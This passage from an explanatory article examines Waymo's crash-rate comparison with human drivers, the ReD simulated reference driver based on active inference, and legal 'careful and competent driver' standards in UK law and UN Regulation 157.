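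These incidents support Landolfi and Dragan's argument more than the case for assertiveness. Every other driver on Interstate 280 was waiting, so a cohesive car would have had a strong reason to wait too. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. A car can get information about an unfamiliar scene by copying what the people nearby are doing, but not by copying the maneuvers people usually make.

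### The crash comparison

On its safety pages, Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says they had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot between areas. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure to account for the 32 percent that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

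The serious-injury result is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. But chance is a poor explanation for so large a difference. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's true average over this distance is nearly nine crashes, which is still about 85 percent below the benchmark.

The reduction varies with the type of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
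|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo's share is close to the 57 percent that Schwarting and colleagues cited. Even so, Waymo's cars had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as the benchmark predicts. A car can avoid most intersection crashes by driving well, but it has less control over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind. Some of the remaining crashes may still come from braking that surprised people, and the counts can't show how many.

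The comparison has several weaknesses. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive ones. Waymo says it can't calculate a benchmark for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The existing benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Because the benchmark covers surface streets, it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where they had problems in 2026.

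Waymo also produces the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company publishes the data, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) described the method in a peer-reviewed journal article covering 56.7 million miles of driving, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

The cars' more assertive style has not visibly worsened this record. The reported reduction in serious-injury crashes was 91 percent when Bindley wrote in December 2025, and it is now 95 percent. Each figure covers all of Waymo's driving up to that time, across a changing mix of cities, so a small deterioration would be slow to show up in them. They also exclude rule-breaking that has not yet hurt anyone, such as the school bus violations that led Waymo to recall its software. Waymo reported no collisions at the time of that recall.

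### ReD, a simulated human driver

Crash statistics compare whole populations of drivers, but to judge a single dangerous encounter, engineers need to know what a good driver could have done. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a simulated human driver that it uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. An earlier model, NIEON, mainly predicts when an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger would react. ReD also simulates how a driver would brake or swerve, and can change the plan as the situation develops.

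Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the underlying model, which researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo developed. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to minimize surprise. At each moment, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. Very slow growth is invisible, as it is to people.
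2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, favoring those that follow traffic rules. If the vehicle has already broken a rule, the driver relaxes that assumption.
3. It checks how badly its current plan would turn out. Collisions, thin safety margins, lost speed, leaving the lane and harsh maneuvers all count as unwelcome surprises.
4. It adds this surprise to a running total. Below a threshold, it continues with its plan.
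5. Once the total reaches the threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. This score falls when a plan is likely to bring about what the driver wants or to reveal useful information.

In one simulation, two cars were traveling at 15 meters per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked. The simulated driver behind it took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to decide on an emergency stop, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. The rear car covered 21 meters in those 1.4 seconds.

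The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it on a third, a car turning right into the driver's path without yielding, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model does more than fit the data used to tune it, though each test involved only one other vehicle, which never reacted to the driver.

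The model also crashes where people crash. When an oncoming car headed straight for them at a medium angle, most human participants collided with it, and so did the model in 82 percent of runs. In both cases, it was unclear which way to escape. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52 percent. In the most urgent version of the right-turn conflict, the model avoided every collision once they removed its slow build-up of surprise.

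Some of the model's most human features therefore make it less safe, which is a strong argument against human-like motion as a goal in emergencies. However, without the build-up of surprise, the model reacted faster but often braked to a stop in the path of a car that was only partly in its lane, and could then no longer steer away. Removing the expectation that others follow the rules also made it drive far too cautiously in ordinary traffic.

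These limits are useful in a benchmark. Engineers can put an automated car and ReD into the same simulated conflict, and if only the car crashes, it should have avoided the crash. If ReD crashes too, the car's crash is weaker evidence of a fault, but that is no reason to stop improving the car. A model trained to copy recorded human driving would make a poor benchmark because recordings contain few emergencies. Schumann and colleagues used the oncoming-car conflict to test an established network trained on recorded driving, and it reproduced human behavior badly.

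Waymo describes ReD as a model of a careful and competent driver. But the researchers tuned it to typical responses in experiments, and the typical participant may not be careful and competent. Waymo's announcement also included no score for the company's own cars. Waymo has released the research code for noncommercial use, so others can test whether ReD is a strict enough standard.

### The careful and competent driver in law

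The phrase "careful and competent" also has a legal meaning. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In June 2025, the government announced it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. British law already holds human drivers to a similar standard, making it an offense to drive below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, so its comparison can't show by itself that a car meets this standard. On Waymo's figures, a careful driver would match the car only with less than a fifth of the average rate of injury crashes and about a twentieth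 of the average rate of serious ones.

UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its guidance includes a numerical model of how a competent and careful driver responds when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 meters before braking begins. The automated car should prevent any crash that this driver could have prevented, and it may brake sooner than any person could.
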